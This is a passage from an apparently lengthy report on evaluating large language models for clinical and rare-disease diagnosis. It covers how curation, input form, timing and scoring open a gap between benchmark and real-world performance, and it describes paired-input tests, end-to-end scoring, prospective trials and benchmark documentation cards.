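*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) seems to measure the gap directly, because it has separate "standardized" and "real-world" levels. The team, which is not the one that built DeepRare, tested ten LLM systems on three kinds of item in Chinese. The 319 guideline-knowledge items are multiple-choice questions. The 852 standardised scenarios state a clinical question and give only the facts needed to answer it. The 365 real-world scenarios each show a patient's complete laboratory report, including irrelevant results, without saying what the problem is.

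Physicians divided the ideal answer to each open question into points. A system's score is the share of the available points it earned, and any answer containing a dangerous error earned none. The systems scored 97.5–99.7% on guideline knowledge, 29.2–65.8% on standardised scenarios and 18.2–44.7% on laboratory reports. Eight of the ten systems did worse on the reports than on the scenarios. Baichuan-M4, a Chinese medical LLM, fell from 65.8% to 37.4%. GLM-5.3 scored about the same on both, and OpenEvidence, an American medical system, rose from 36.3% to 44.7%.

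None of these differences isolates one part of the gap, because form, curation, case mix and scoring all change together. The researchers say that the two sets cover different clinical content and use different marking schemes, so the sets can't be compared as though they differed only in tidiness. Timing is the one part that should matter little, because a laboratory report is not written with the diagnosis in mind.

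A breakdown of the laboratory scores suggests that clutter was not the main difficulty. On average, the systems earned 77.0% of the points for spotting the relevant information in the report, but 16.5% for matching it to evidence and 16.0% for recommending what to do next. The matching points required an answer to name a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompt had asked only for an interpretation of the case. A system could therefore interpret the report correctly and still lose those points. Readers who see only the headline scores might blame messy records for losses that come partly from the marking scheme.

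The reports are also short. The average prompt was 666 tokens, seven times as long as a standardised scenario but about a fiftieth of the length of the average pregnancy record. "Real-world" can therefore describe anything from a page of test results to half a year of notes, and a model that handles the first may still fail on the second.

### When the program has to ask

Microsoft's MAI-DxO study seems at first to contradict these findings. MAI-DxO has several LLM agents act as a panel of doctors who propose questions and tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Science* on October 22, reports that the system diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General physicians scored 22% on such cases, or 36% if they could look things up. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO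 scored 80% and physicians 47%.

*SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, gives the program under test a brief case summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis. The program then asks questions and orders tests one at a time, each at a price, until it commits to a diagnosis. An LLM called the gatekeeper has the full text of the case and replies with the real result, or with a realistic invented one if the case has none. Another LLM scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

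This task is harder and more lifelike than naming a disease from a complete description. The results are strong evidence that current systems can decide what to ask, which Hager and colleagues' models did badly. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that much of the improvement came from better underlying LLMs, with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 performing best, and that the panel design added to it. So the weakness that Hager and colleagues measured in 2024 is at least much smaller in the best systems.

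The results are much weaker evidence about reading real notes, because MAI-DxO never reads any. The gatekeeper finds the relevant passage in the text and returns only that. A question about the patient's medicines gets an answer about medicines, so MAI-DxO skips the hard part of ObGynLongBench, which is finding a single line among 25 notes or deciding which of two conflicting entries is right.

Hindsight may also have helped. The journal cases are published articles about diagnosed patients, and the emergency cases come from MIMIC-IV in a form that Nori and colleagues describe as closer to discharge summaries. The gatekeeper's replies therefore draw on text written when the diagnosis was known. In the hindsight audit, which used weaker LLMs, retrospective histories gave agents that order tests an advantage of several points. That would not explain a 33-point lead over physicians, who faced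 the same kind of case.

Comparing the two sets of cases also gives a rough idea of how case mix affects scores. Physicians scored 11 points higher on the emergency cases than on the journal cases, which is expected if typical cases are easier, but MAI-DxO scored 3 points lower. The system may have had extra help on the journal cases, perhaps because its training data included similar articles. Alternatively, hospital records may limit everyone's score, because the recorded diagnosis is sometimes arguable or the case lacks a decisive result. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations, but the system's lead over physicians shrank from 47 points to 33 on the more ordinary cases. The comparison did not include specialists, who would normally handle the hardest cases.

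Results also depend on what a program has to produce. In a study from Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, LLMs named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had comprehensive data, but failed more than 80% of the time to give an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of possibilities that a doctor considers early on (TechTarget reported the results in April 2026). The two tasks differ in both timing and scoring, since the list comes when less is known and can be wrong in more ways than a single answer. Microsoft's score counts only the final diagnosis.

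### Size and direction across tasks

In these other fields, messier input nearly always lowered scores. Scores fell for all three models that had to request information about abdominal pain, all 17 that read pregnancy records and all five that sorted cancer diagnoses. In rare disease, however, RareSeek-R1 and RaDaR did far better on full narratives than on extracted terms.

The most likely reason is that the tidy version in ObGynLongBench contains every fact needed for the answer, so the full record can add only clutter, while a list of HPO terms lacks some of those facts and the full text restores them. For the girl with KCNQ2 encephalopathy, an LLM would probably do better with the doctor's note than with her six terms, but it might do better still with just two facts from the note, her quick response to carbamazepine and her father's newborn seizures. In the five-part sum, $\Delta_{\text{curation}}$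 is usually negative for LLMs as well as for matching tools, and $\Delta_{\text{form}}$ is positive when the narrative contains evidence that the list leaves out. The sign of the total depends on which is larger in magnitude.

Most of the falls in score lie between 9 and 17 points, but that similarity is partly accidental because the tests count different things. A multiple-choice test gives some credit for guessing, so a 15-point fall there is a larger loss of skill than the same fall on an open question. No standard deduction converts a benchmark score into a clinical one.

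Better models may lose fewer points, although clear exceptions make this tentative. GPT-4o lost 9 points on the cancer entries where GPT-3.5 had lost 13, and Gemini-3-Flash had one of the smallest falls on the pregnancy records. But Gemma-4-26B, which scored within a point of Gemini-3-Flash on selected evidence, lost 17.5 points on the full record and fell behind Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model. Rankings can therefore change along with scores. In the Chinese benchmark, the order of the ten systems on standardised scenarios was barely related to their order on laboratory reports, with a rank correlation of 0.19 (1 would mean an identical order), although ten systems are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The agents in the hindsight audit kept nearly the same order, but neither of their inputs required a long search.

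## Evaluation designs that measure or narrow the gap

The pregnancy benchmark isolated the effect of curation by having every model answer the same questions about the same women three times, with a different part of the record each time. Researchers who have rare-disease patients' original notes can build the same kind of paired-input test.

### The same patients in several forms

For the girl with KCNQ2 encephalopathy, the test would need four versions of her case. A curator who doesn't know the genetic result picks HPO terms from her notes, and extraction software produces a second list from the same notes. The third version is the full text, and the fourth is a presentation-time record that stops on day 3 of her life. The system diagnoses her from each version separately. The patients and the scoring rule stay the same, so case mix and scoring can't cause differences between versions.

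| Versions compared | What changes | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Curated terms and extracted terms | who or what picks the terms | curation |
| Curated terms and full notes | the wording, the evidence that has no HPO term, and who finds the relevant facts | form, mixed with curation |
| Full notes and presentation-time record | the date at which the record stops | timing |

Suppose researchers give an LLM the curated terms and then the full notes of 200 patients, with these invented results:

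| | Right from the notes | Wrong from the notes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from curated terms | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Wrong from curated terms | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| Total | 78 | 122 | 200 |

The LLM is right for 50% of patients from the terms and 39% from the notes. The 60 patients it always diagnosed and the 82 it never did reveal nothing about which input is better, so the evidence comes from the other 58. If the input made no difference, those 58 should split about evenly. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, measures how far the actual split of 40 to 18 is from even:

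$$\chi^2 = \frac{(40-18)^2}{40+18} = \frac{484}{58} \approx 8.3$$

Chance alone would produce a value this large about 0.4% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the 11-point difference is

$$0.11 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{58 - 22^2/200}}{200} \approx 0.11 \pm 0.07$$

or about 4 to 18 points. The table also shows that the LLM diagnosed 118 patients (59%) from at least one version, so a system that used both could gain at most 9 points over the terms alone.

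If the researchers had tested the terms on one group of 200 patients and the notes on a different 200, the same percentages would have given a wider interval, about 1 to 21 points. Matching the precision of the paired test would take about 350 patients per group, or 700 in all.

Different patient groups also have different diseases, and adding more patients doesn't correct for this. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026) pooled 19 results from 15 studies. Average Top-1 accuracy was 39.6% from HPO terms and 47.3% from clinical text. The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.35), and they describe the two as comparable. But accuracy averaged 52.0% on RareBench and 21.7% on Phenopacket Store, so the choice of patients could hide a large effect of the input format. When RaDaR, a compact rare-disease LLM, was tested on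 the same hospital patients in both formats, its Top-5 accuracy differed by about 33 points.

Pairing also reduces the effect of wrong labels. If a hospital recorded the wrong diagnosis for a patient, the LLM will usually be marked wrong on both versions, so that patient drops out of the comparison.

Researchers should publish how many patients the model got right from both full text and terms, from full text only, from terms only, and from neither, because the two accuracy percentages alone don't determine the result of McNemar's test. At Xijing Hospital, RaDaR was right for about 23 of 27 patients from full text and 15 from terms. If full text gave the right answer for all 15 of those patients and 8 more, the exact test gives P = 0.008. If RaDaR was right for 12 patients only from full text and for 4 only from terms, P is 0.08. The overlap hardly matters for the 211 patients at Peking Union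 Medical College Hospital, since even the least favourable overlap gives a McNemar statistic of about 22.

LLMs can also answer the same prompt differently on different runs. *Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models* (2026) ran 14 LLMs five times on each case, asking which specialist the patient should see first. The share of runs that gave a model's most common answer ranged from 78% for Llama 3.1 8B to 97% for Claude Opus 4.5. Some of the 58 patients in the example might therefore have switched even if the LLM had read the same notes twice. Running each version several times shows how much switching to expect from chance.

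The main obstacle to a paired test is getting the notes, which Phenopacket Store doesn't include. Even with good pairing, the result holds only for patients like those in the test.

### Charging extraction errors to the system

In end-to-end scoring, the system receives the original note and is scored on its final list of diagnoses, so errors at any step count against it. If extraction software misses "floppy" in the girl's note and the matching tool then ranks the wrong disease first, the answer is wrong, even if the matching tool correctly handled the terms it received.

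Developers often test the extraction program and the matching tool separately, scoring the first on agreement with clinicians and the second on curated terms. Neither score predicts how well the two perform together. In the Beijing comparison of extraction programs, the one that produced the least precise list of terms led to the best diagnoses.

End-to-end scoring also counts patients as failures when term extraction fails. Zhao and colleagues, who built DeepRare, dropped 8,278 of 14,098 rare-disease patients in Shanghai because their software could not extract usable terms. DeepRare's Top-1 accuracy in Shanghai was 58.3%. If that held for all 5,820 remaining patients and every dropped patient counted as a failure, accuracy would be about 24%. This figure is too harsh a measure of the program, since some of the dropped records probably contained too little information for any doctor to make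 a diagnosis. A hospital deciding whether to install DeepRare would still want to know both figures.

Starting a matching tool and an LLM from the same clinical note allows a fair comparison between them. This design measures the effects of curation and input form together, so a low score doesn't show which step failed. Researchers can investigate by rerunning the pipeline with a curator's terms in place of the extracted ones, which makes it a paired-input test. The result applies only to the pipeline tested, as with Exomiser's 5.7% on hospital records.

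### Stopping the record at a fixed date

Zhu and colleagues, who audited hindsight in emergency records, recommend building cases from information documented at presentation, or reporting a presentation-time score next to every other score. The benchmark builder picks a cutoff, such as the end of the first visit, and keeps only information time-stamped before it. The system then diagnoses the same patients from the shortened record and from the complete one. The difference between the two scores is the part of the gap due to timing and, as in the audit, an upper limit on the effect of hindsight.

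Early records can still contain the diagnosis, for example in a referral letter. The builder should delete mentions of it from every version without leaving a placeholder, since the placeholder became a clue in the audit. Deletion also removes mentions of conditions the patient was already known to have, so it is worth reporting scores with and without deletion.

The audit also showed that comparing average probabilities can hide a difference in accuracy. One planned test compared the average probability that two text classifiers gave to the correct diagnosis. The first classifier read the chief complaint and the second read the benchmark-style summary. The averages differed by only 0.002, although the second classifier's accuracy was 13.4 points higher. A given probability did not mean the same thing for both classifiers. Comparing accuracy avoids this problem.

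Published case reports can be cut short in a similar way. RareArena, a collection of reworded case reports, ends some cases before any decisive test, such as genome sequencing, and others just before the final diagnosis. Chen, Zhou and colleagues found that RaDaR's Top-5 accuracy was 42.5% on the early cases and 70.3% on the late ones. The two sets don't contain all the same patients, so part of the 28-point difference comes from case mix. The people who wrote the original reports also knew the diagnosis in both sets.

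Term lists can also be shortened. The specialist-choice test used cases from RareBench and kept only findings that a doctor could obtain at a first visit. But some of those findings may not have been present yet. The girl's developmental delay would pass the filter, although nobody could have seen it on day 3. The marking was also lenient, because any of several specialties could count as correct. Rheumatology was acceptable for 72 of the 83 patients from the Hannover clinic, so a program that always answered "rheumatology" would have scored 87% on those cases.

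Restricting a model's input to what is known at the first visit makes a test more realistic, but the mix of patients has to be realistic as well. *RareLens* (2026) presents RareAlert, an LLM that estimates from the history and examination at the first visit whether a patient has any rare disease. Its developers intend it for every patient, not only those whom a doctor already suspects of having one. On 31,505 test cases its AUC was 0.917, which means that, given one patient with a rare disease and one without, it rated the first as the higher risk 91.7% of the time. GPT-5 scored 0.905. Of the patients whom RareAlert flagged, 81.8% had a rare disease, but as with the classifier in the DeepRare study, that share would be far lower in a practice where few patients have one.

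Chen, Zhou and colleagues replayed 113 patients' records visit by visit and compared the first visit at which RaDaR listed the right disease with the first at which a doctor wrote down a suspicion of it. RaDaR listed the disease earlier for 61.1% of patients, at the same visit for 25.7%, and never for 13.3%. On average it was 1.9 months ahead (95% CI 0.6 to 3.2).

The comparison favors RaDaR, which could list up to ten diseases at every visit without penalty for wrong ones, whereas a doctor who writes down a suspicion usually has to act on it. Every patient had a rare disease, so the replay can't measure how often the program would have raised a false alarm. The gain is also small compared with the whole delay, which averaged 46 months from first symptom to a doctor's suspicion. Of those months, 40 came before the patients reached the hospitals in the study.

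### Notes written from term lists

When patients have no real clinical notes, researchers can have an LLM write notes from their phenotype terms. In *LatentDx*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) pooled RareBench, Phenopacket Store and a related public collection into CrossRare-Bench, keeping only diseases with at least 10 cases, which left 8,022 patients with 235 diseases. For a second version, CrossRare-Bench-Text, they had GPT-5.5 turn each patient's terms into a clinical narrative. They gave it only the names of the terms, not the disease or the gene, and then screened the narratives for disease names.

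They built the benchmark to test LatentDx, a system for hospitals that can't share records. Each hospital's model reads similar past cases from its own files and passes on a short block of internal numbers instead of text, which another model uses to make the diagnosis. The researchers compared it with other ways of sharing cases and with no sharing at all. These are some of the results for the 401 test patients, as the percentage of exact matches to the OMIM code, from term lists and then from narratives:

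| Model | Patient's case only | With similar cases from one hospital | LatentDx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 3 → 4 | 57 → 56 | 64 → 62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 → 2 | 39 → 44 | 73 → 64 |
| MediPhi 3.8B | 3 → 5 | 49 → 46 | 59 → 57 |

The researchers ran eight methods on both versions with all three models. The changes ranged from a fall of 13 points to a gain of 10, and they average out to less than one point. This agrees with other evidence that narrative style alone does little to improve an LLM's performance, such as the hindsight audit, where rewriting added 1.5 points. All three models are very small, though, and a stronger one might respond differently.

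The patients and the underlying facts don't change, so the design isolates wording, which is only one component of form, and can't restore missing evidence. GPT-5.5 could turn the girl's six terms into a fluent paragraph, but it couldn't know about the carbamazepine or her father. Mentioning carbamazepine would be worse, because it would mean that GPT-5.5 had recognised the likely disease and added a typical detail, which a screen for disease names wouldn't catch. The notes that Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 write from Phenopacket Store have the same limits.

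Generated notes are also cleaner than real ones. Wang and colleagues point out that theirs have no abbreviations, transcription errors or personal habits of phrasing, and no negative findings scattered across sections. A small change in score between lists and generated notes therefore doesn't show how well a system will perform on real charts.

### Tests inside a record system

Another approach is to test the LLM in the kind of record system a doctor would use. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks in 21 specialties, based on real cases at Stanford in which a primary care doctor sent a written question to a specialist, who answered after reading the patient's record. Each task runs in its own copy of a working record system, loaded with that patient's data and accessed through the same standard interface that commercial systems use. The LLM has to look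 up information, reach a conclusion, place orders and write a note, which takes 27 tool calls on average.

Graders check 670 intermediate steps. For some, software inspects the record afterwards to check, for example, whether the LLM prescribed the right drug at the right dose. A panel of 11 physicians reviewed the tasks. GPT-5.5 was the best of 12 LLMs and completed 46% of the tasks, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 (32%) and the best model with downloadable weights, DeepSeek V4-Pro (19%). It succeeded in all three attempts on only 28% of the tasks.

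These tasks combine long records, unselected data and real decisions, so their scores are closer to performance in use than any term-list score. But because each task has only one version, the scores can't show how many failures would disappear if the LLM were given the relevant facts. Liu and colleagues found errors in retrieval, reasoning and order placement, and no single step accounted for the failures.

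*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) tests retrieval separately. Its benchmark, BRIE, has 508 questions that a doctor admitting a patient might want answered from the old notes. The questions cover 68 patients, who had a median of 400 notes each. An LLM wrote the questions and answers, using only evidence from notes that predate the admission note, and physicians reviewed all of them. For 63 questions, the oldest evidence is more than 180,000 tokens back in the record.

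One study split each reference answer into separate facts and counted how many a model's answer included. The best of nine LLMs, Claude Opus 4.7, included 78% of the facts. The main problem was omission, since the record supported 99.2% of the facts in a sample of answers. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 tools to search the record lowered its recall by 8 points compared with giving it the most recent notes.

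BRIE measures how well a model finds relevant information in patient records, such as the father's seizures in an old note. Curated term lists make this skill unnecessary because, as in Phenopacket Store, a curator has already done this kind of work. However, BRIE doesn't measure diagnosis, and its questions come from the admission note, so they reflect what one doctor already considered relevant. Its question-writing program can be rerun on new patients, which offers some protection against models that have memorised a benchmark. A rerun on admissions from two years later produced a set about as hard as the old one.

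In *AIPatient Arena*, Niu, Yu and colleagues (2026) test whether an LLM can gather the facts by asking for them. They converted the records of 437 intensive-care patients into networks linking symptoms, medicines, past illnesses and results. A simulated patient answers questions from its network, and the LLM plays the doctor. An automated evaluator scores the consultation from 0 to 5 on eight aspects, deducting points for specified faults such as repeating a question. They also applied the method to two outside groups of 119 and 67 patients to check whether it works beyond the original dataset.

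In the main group, 12 LLMs scored 4.4 to 5.0 for questioning technique but 2.6 to 3.6 for diagnosis and 2.1 to 3.0 for covering the relevant information. Nearly all failed to follow up vague answers in more than 90% of consultations. GPT-5.5 had the best overall score but left out past medical history in 93% of cases. A benchmark that supplies the facts would not reveal this weakness in gathering information. However, the simulated patient's facts come from the completed record of a hospital stay, already sorted into categories, so they are tidier than what a real patient says and may reflect hindsight.

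None of the three benchmarks is about rare disease. A rare-disease version would need patients with confirmed diagnoses and their full records from before anyone suspected the diagnosis. Few hospitals have many such patients.

### Tests on patients whose diagnosis is still unknown

A prospective test enrols patients before their diagnoses are known. In a silent prospective test, the system reads records as they accumulate and stores its suggestions out of doctors' sight, and researchers score the suggestions once the diagnosis is made. The input, timing and mix of patients are the same as in the clinic, so the test measures $S_{\text{clinic}}$ directly. It doesn't divide the gap into parts unless the researchers also build a list of phenotype terms for each patient.

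In the second form, clinicians see the suggestions and decide what to do. This adds the human step that the five-part sum leaves out. Unlike a silent test, it also biases the reference diagnosis, because clinicians will order tests for the diseases the program suggests and are then more likely to find those than others.

Nguyen and colleagues searched the literature up to February 2026, and none of the 15 studies they included had prospective clinical validation. They rated every result at high risk of bias, usually because the test cases might have been in the models' training data. Outside that set, Yu, Chen and colleagues combined retrospective and prospective work on LLMs' accuracy and on how their answers influence physicians, in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*.

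The most informative rare-disease trial of 2026 was a compromise in which real doctors used a tool called RaDaR on past cases. Chen, Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned 84 physicians from 28 hospitals to diagnose five cases in their own field, with either internet search alone or search plus RaDaR. Among the 76 who finished, accuracy was 28.0% with search alone and 49.4% with RaDaR, a 21-point difference (95% CI 11 to 32). Both groups had scored between 11% and 14% without any help. Time per case was about the same in both groups.

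RaDaR also made the physicians more confident when they were wrong. Those using it reported high confidence in 65.9% of their incorrect diagnoses, compared with 27.1% in the group without it. Given the error rates, confident mistakes rose from about 20% of all cases to about 33%, even though accuracy improved. Testing the program alone would not have revealed this. The trial had no live patients, so it can't show whether patients would have had a diagnosis sooner.

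Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a weaker design in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*. Physicians diagnosed cases drawn from 40 rare bone and joint conditions, then reconsidered the same cases later that day with LLM suggestions. Any improvement could therefore come partly from having more time to think.

A larger trial with a stronger design is in preparation. The registry entry reproduced in Veeva's *artificial intelligence for rare disease diagnosis* describes a multicentre randomised study, with a balanced crossover, of a diagnostic system from Peking Union Medical College Hospital. Each physician works on some cases with the system and on others without it, in varying order, and so serves as their own comparison. Syfrah, a trial-tracking site, lists the study as not yet recruiting, with a target of 150 participants at 13 sites and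 a start date of June 2026.

Progress will probably stay slow. Chen, Zhou and colleagues expect that a randomised trial in routine care could take years, because patients are scarce and diagnosis takes a long time. Their 113 patients averaged nearly six months and more than four visits at the study hospitals before a doctor suspected the disease. If only half the patients who enter a silent test get a firm diagnosis, researchers would need to enrol 400 to reach the 200 in the worked example.

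### Writing down what a benchmark assumes

Raman and colleagues propose a measure that takes less work, the BenchmarkCard. The designers of a benchmark answer a fixed set of factual questions about how they made it, and anyone who wants to use the scores then marks whether each answer holds in their own setting. The card below, filled in for this report, covers the term-list benchmark of 5,213 patients that Reese and colleagues published. Its imagined user is a children's hospital that wants an LLM to read outpatient notes before genetic testing. The questions about dates, patients and clues are additions to Raman and colleagues' example.

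| Question | The benchmark | Does it hold at the hospital? |
|---|---|---|
| What is the task? | Rank possible diseases from HPO terms | Partly. The LLM will read notes. |
| Who prepared the examples? | Experts, who chose terms from 726 publications | No. Busy doctors write the notes, and nobody selects the facts. |
| Is the information complete? | No. Treatments and DNA data are missing. | No. The notes include treatments, along with much that is irrelevant. |
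| When does the information date from? | Often from after the diagnosis | No. The hospital has only what doctors have found so far. |
| Who are the patients? | People with one of 378 known genetic diseases | No. Many will have something else. |
| Can the input give away the answer? | Sometimes. A symptom may share a word with the disease's name. | Partly. Notes may name a suspected disease. |
| One prompt or a conversation? | One prompt | Yes, if staff submit each record once. |
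| Is the LLM's answer the final decision? | Yes | No. A doctor reads the list and orders tests. |
| What counts as success? | The recorded disease, or a close group, is on the list | Partly. The hospital cares whether the child gets the right test. |

The card shows which parts of the gap to measure first. Only one row is a clear yes, but that doesn't show that the benchmark is useless to this hospital. The card also doesn't show the direction or size of any error, and its answers are limited by how aware the designers are of their own choices.

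Raman and colleagues separate task assumptions, which a better benchmark can fix, from outcome assumptions, which need evidence about what people do. Whether the user sends one prompt or has a conversation is a task assumption, and whether the LLM's answer is the final decision is an outcome assumption. In the trial with lay users that they analysed, task assumptions accounted for 31 points of the fall from 95% to 34%, and outcome assumptions for 30. They also cite a study in which health workers liked notes written with an LLM's help but became no better at deciding which patients needed tests, so the workers' opinion of the notes was a poor guide to whether their decisions had improved. They recommend starting with the benchmark, then checking the assumptions and measuring performance again.

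Some rows on the card can be based on an automatic check. In *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis*, a program searches every input for disease codes, gene symbols, variant descriptions and publication numbers. To test the search, the researchers planted a disease name in a symptom label and confirmed that the program found it.

### Why term lists will remain in use

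Better designs cost more to build and run. Fifteen physicians reviewed BRIE's questions, and running Claude Opus 4.7 on the benchmark costs nearly $2 per question, judging by Cahoon and colleagues' estimate that reading only the 50 most relevant documents per patient would save about $837, or 86% of the total. A list of 16 terms costs a small fraction of a cent to process, so a developer can test every new version of a model on thousands of patients.

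Term lists are also easier than patient records to share without compromising privacy. Chen, Zhou and colleagues have not, for privacy reasons, published the hospital records on which they tested RaDaR. Anyone who wants to rerun that test must request access with a research proposal and a data-use plan, and may be refused. The hospitals in LatentDx's simulated network broadcast the patient's HPO terms to one another freely, because the designers considered them safe to share. Sending a model's uncompressed internal state instead of text gave little protection. An attacker's program recovered the exact disease of the past case from it in 97–99% of attempts, compared with 38–40% from LatentDx's compressed blocks and 27% with nothing transmitted. An unusual combination of terms could still identify someone with a very rare disease, but a term list discloses far less than a chart.

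The third reason is that hospital diagnoses are harder to match to a code than those of published patients, which a laboratory has usually confirmed and a curator has coded. Chen, Zhou and colleagues therefore had to mark answers for their hospital patients by a different rule from the one they used for RareArena. On RareArena, an answer could earn credit for naming a broader group with fewer than ten member diseases, but in the hospitals it had to name the recorded disease or a synonym. Scores under the two rules aren't strictly comparable. An LLM marked the answers. In earlier checks on RareArena, its agreement with clinicians was very good for the first suggestion (kappa of 0.95 and 0.97) and somewhat lower for the first five (0.83 and 0.87).

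A team that has both lists and notes for a few hundred patients could run the paired test on those patients, then use the measured difference to adjust scores from thousands of patients who have only lists. With 200 pairs, as in the worked example, the adjustment would be uncertain by about 7 points in either direction. The difference would have to be measured again for each new system, because a matching tool's score and an LLM's score can change in opposite directions between lists and notes.
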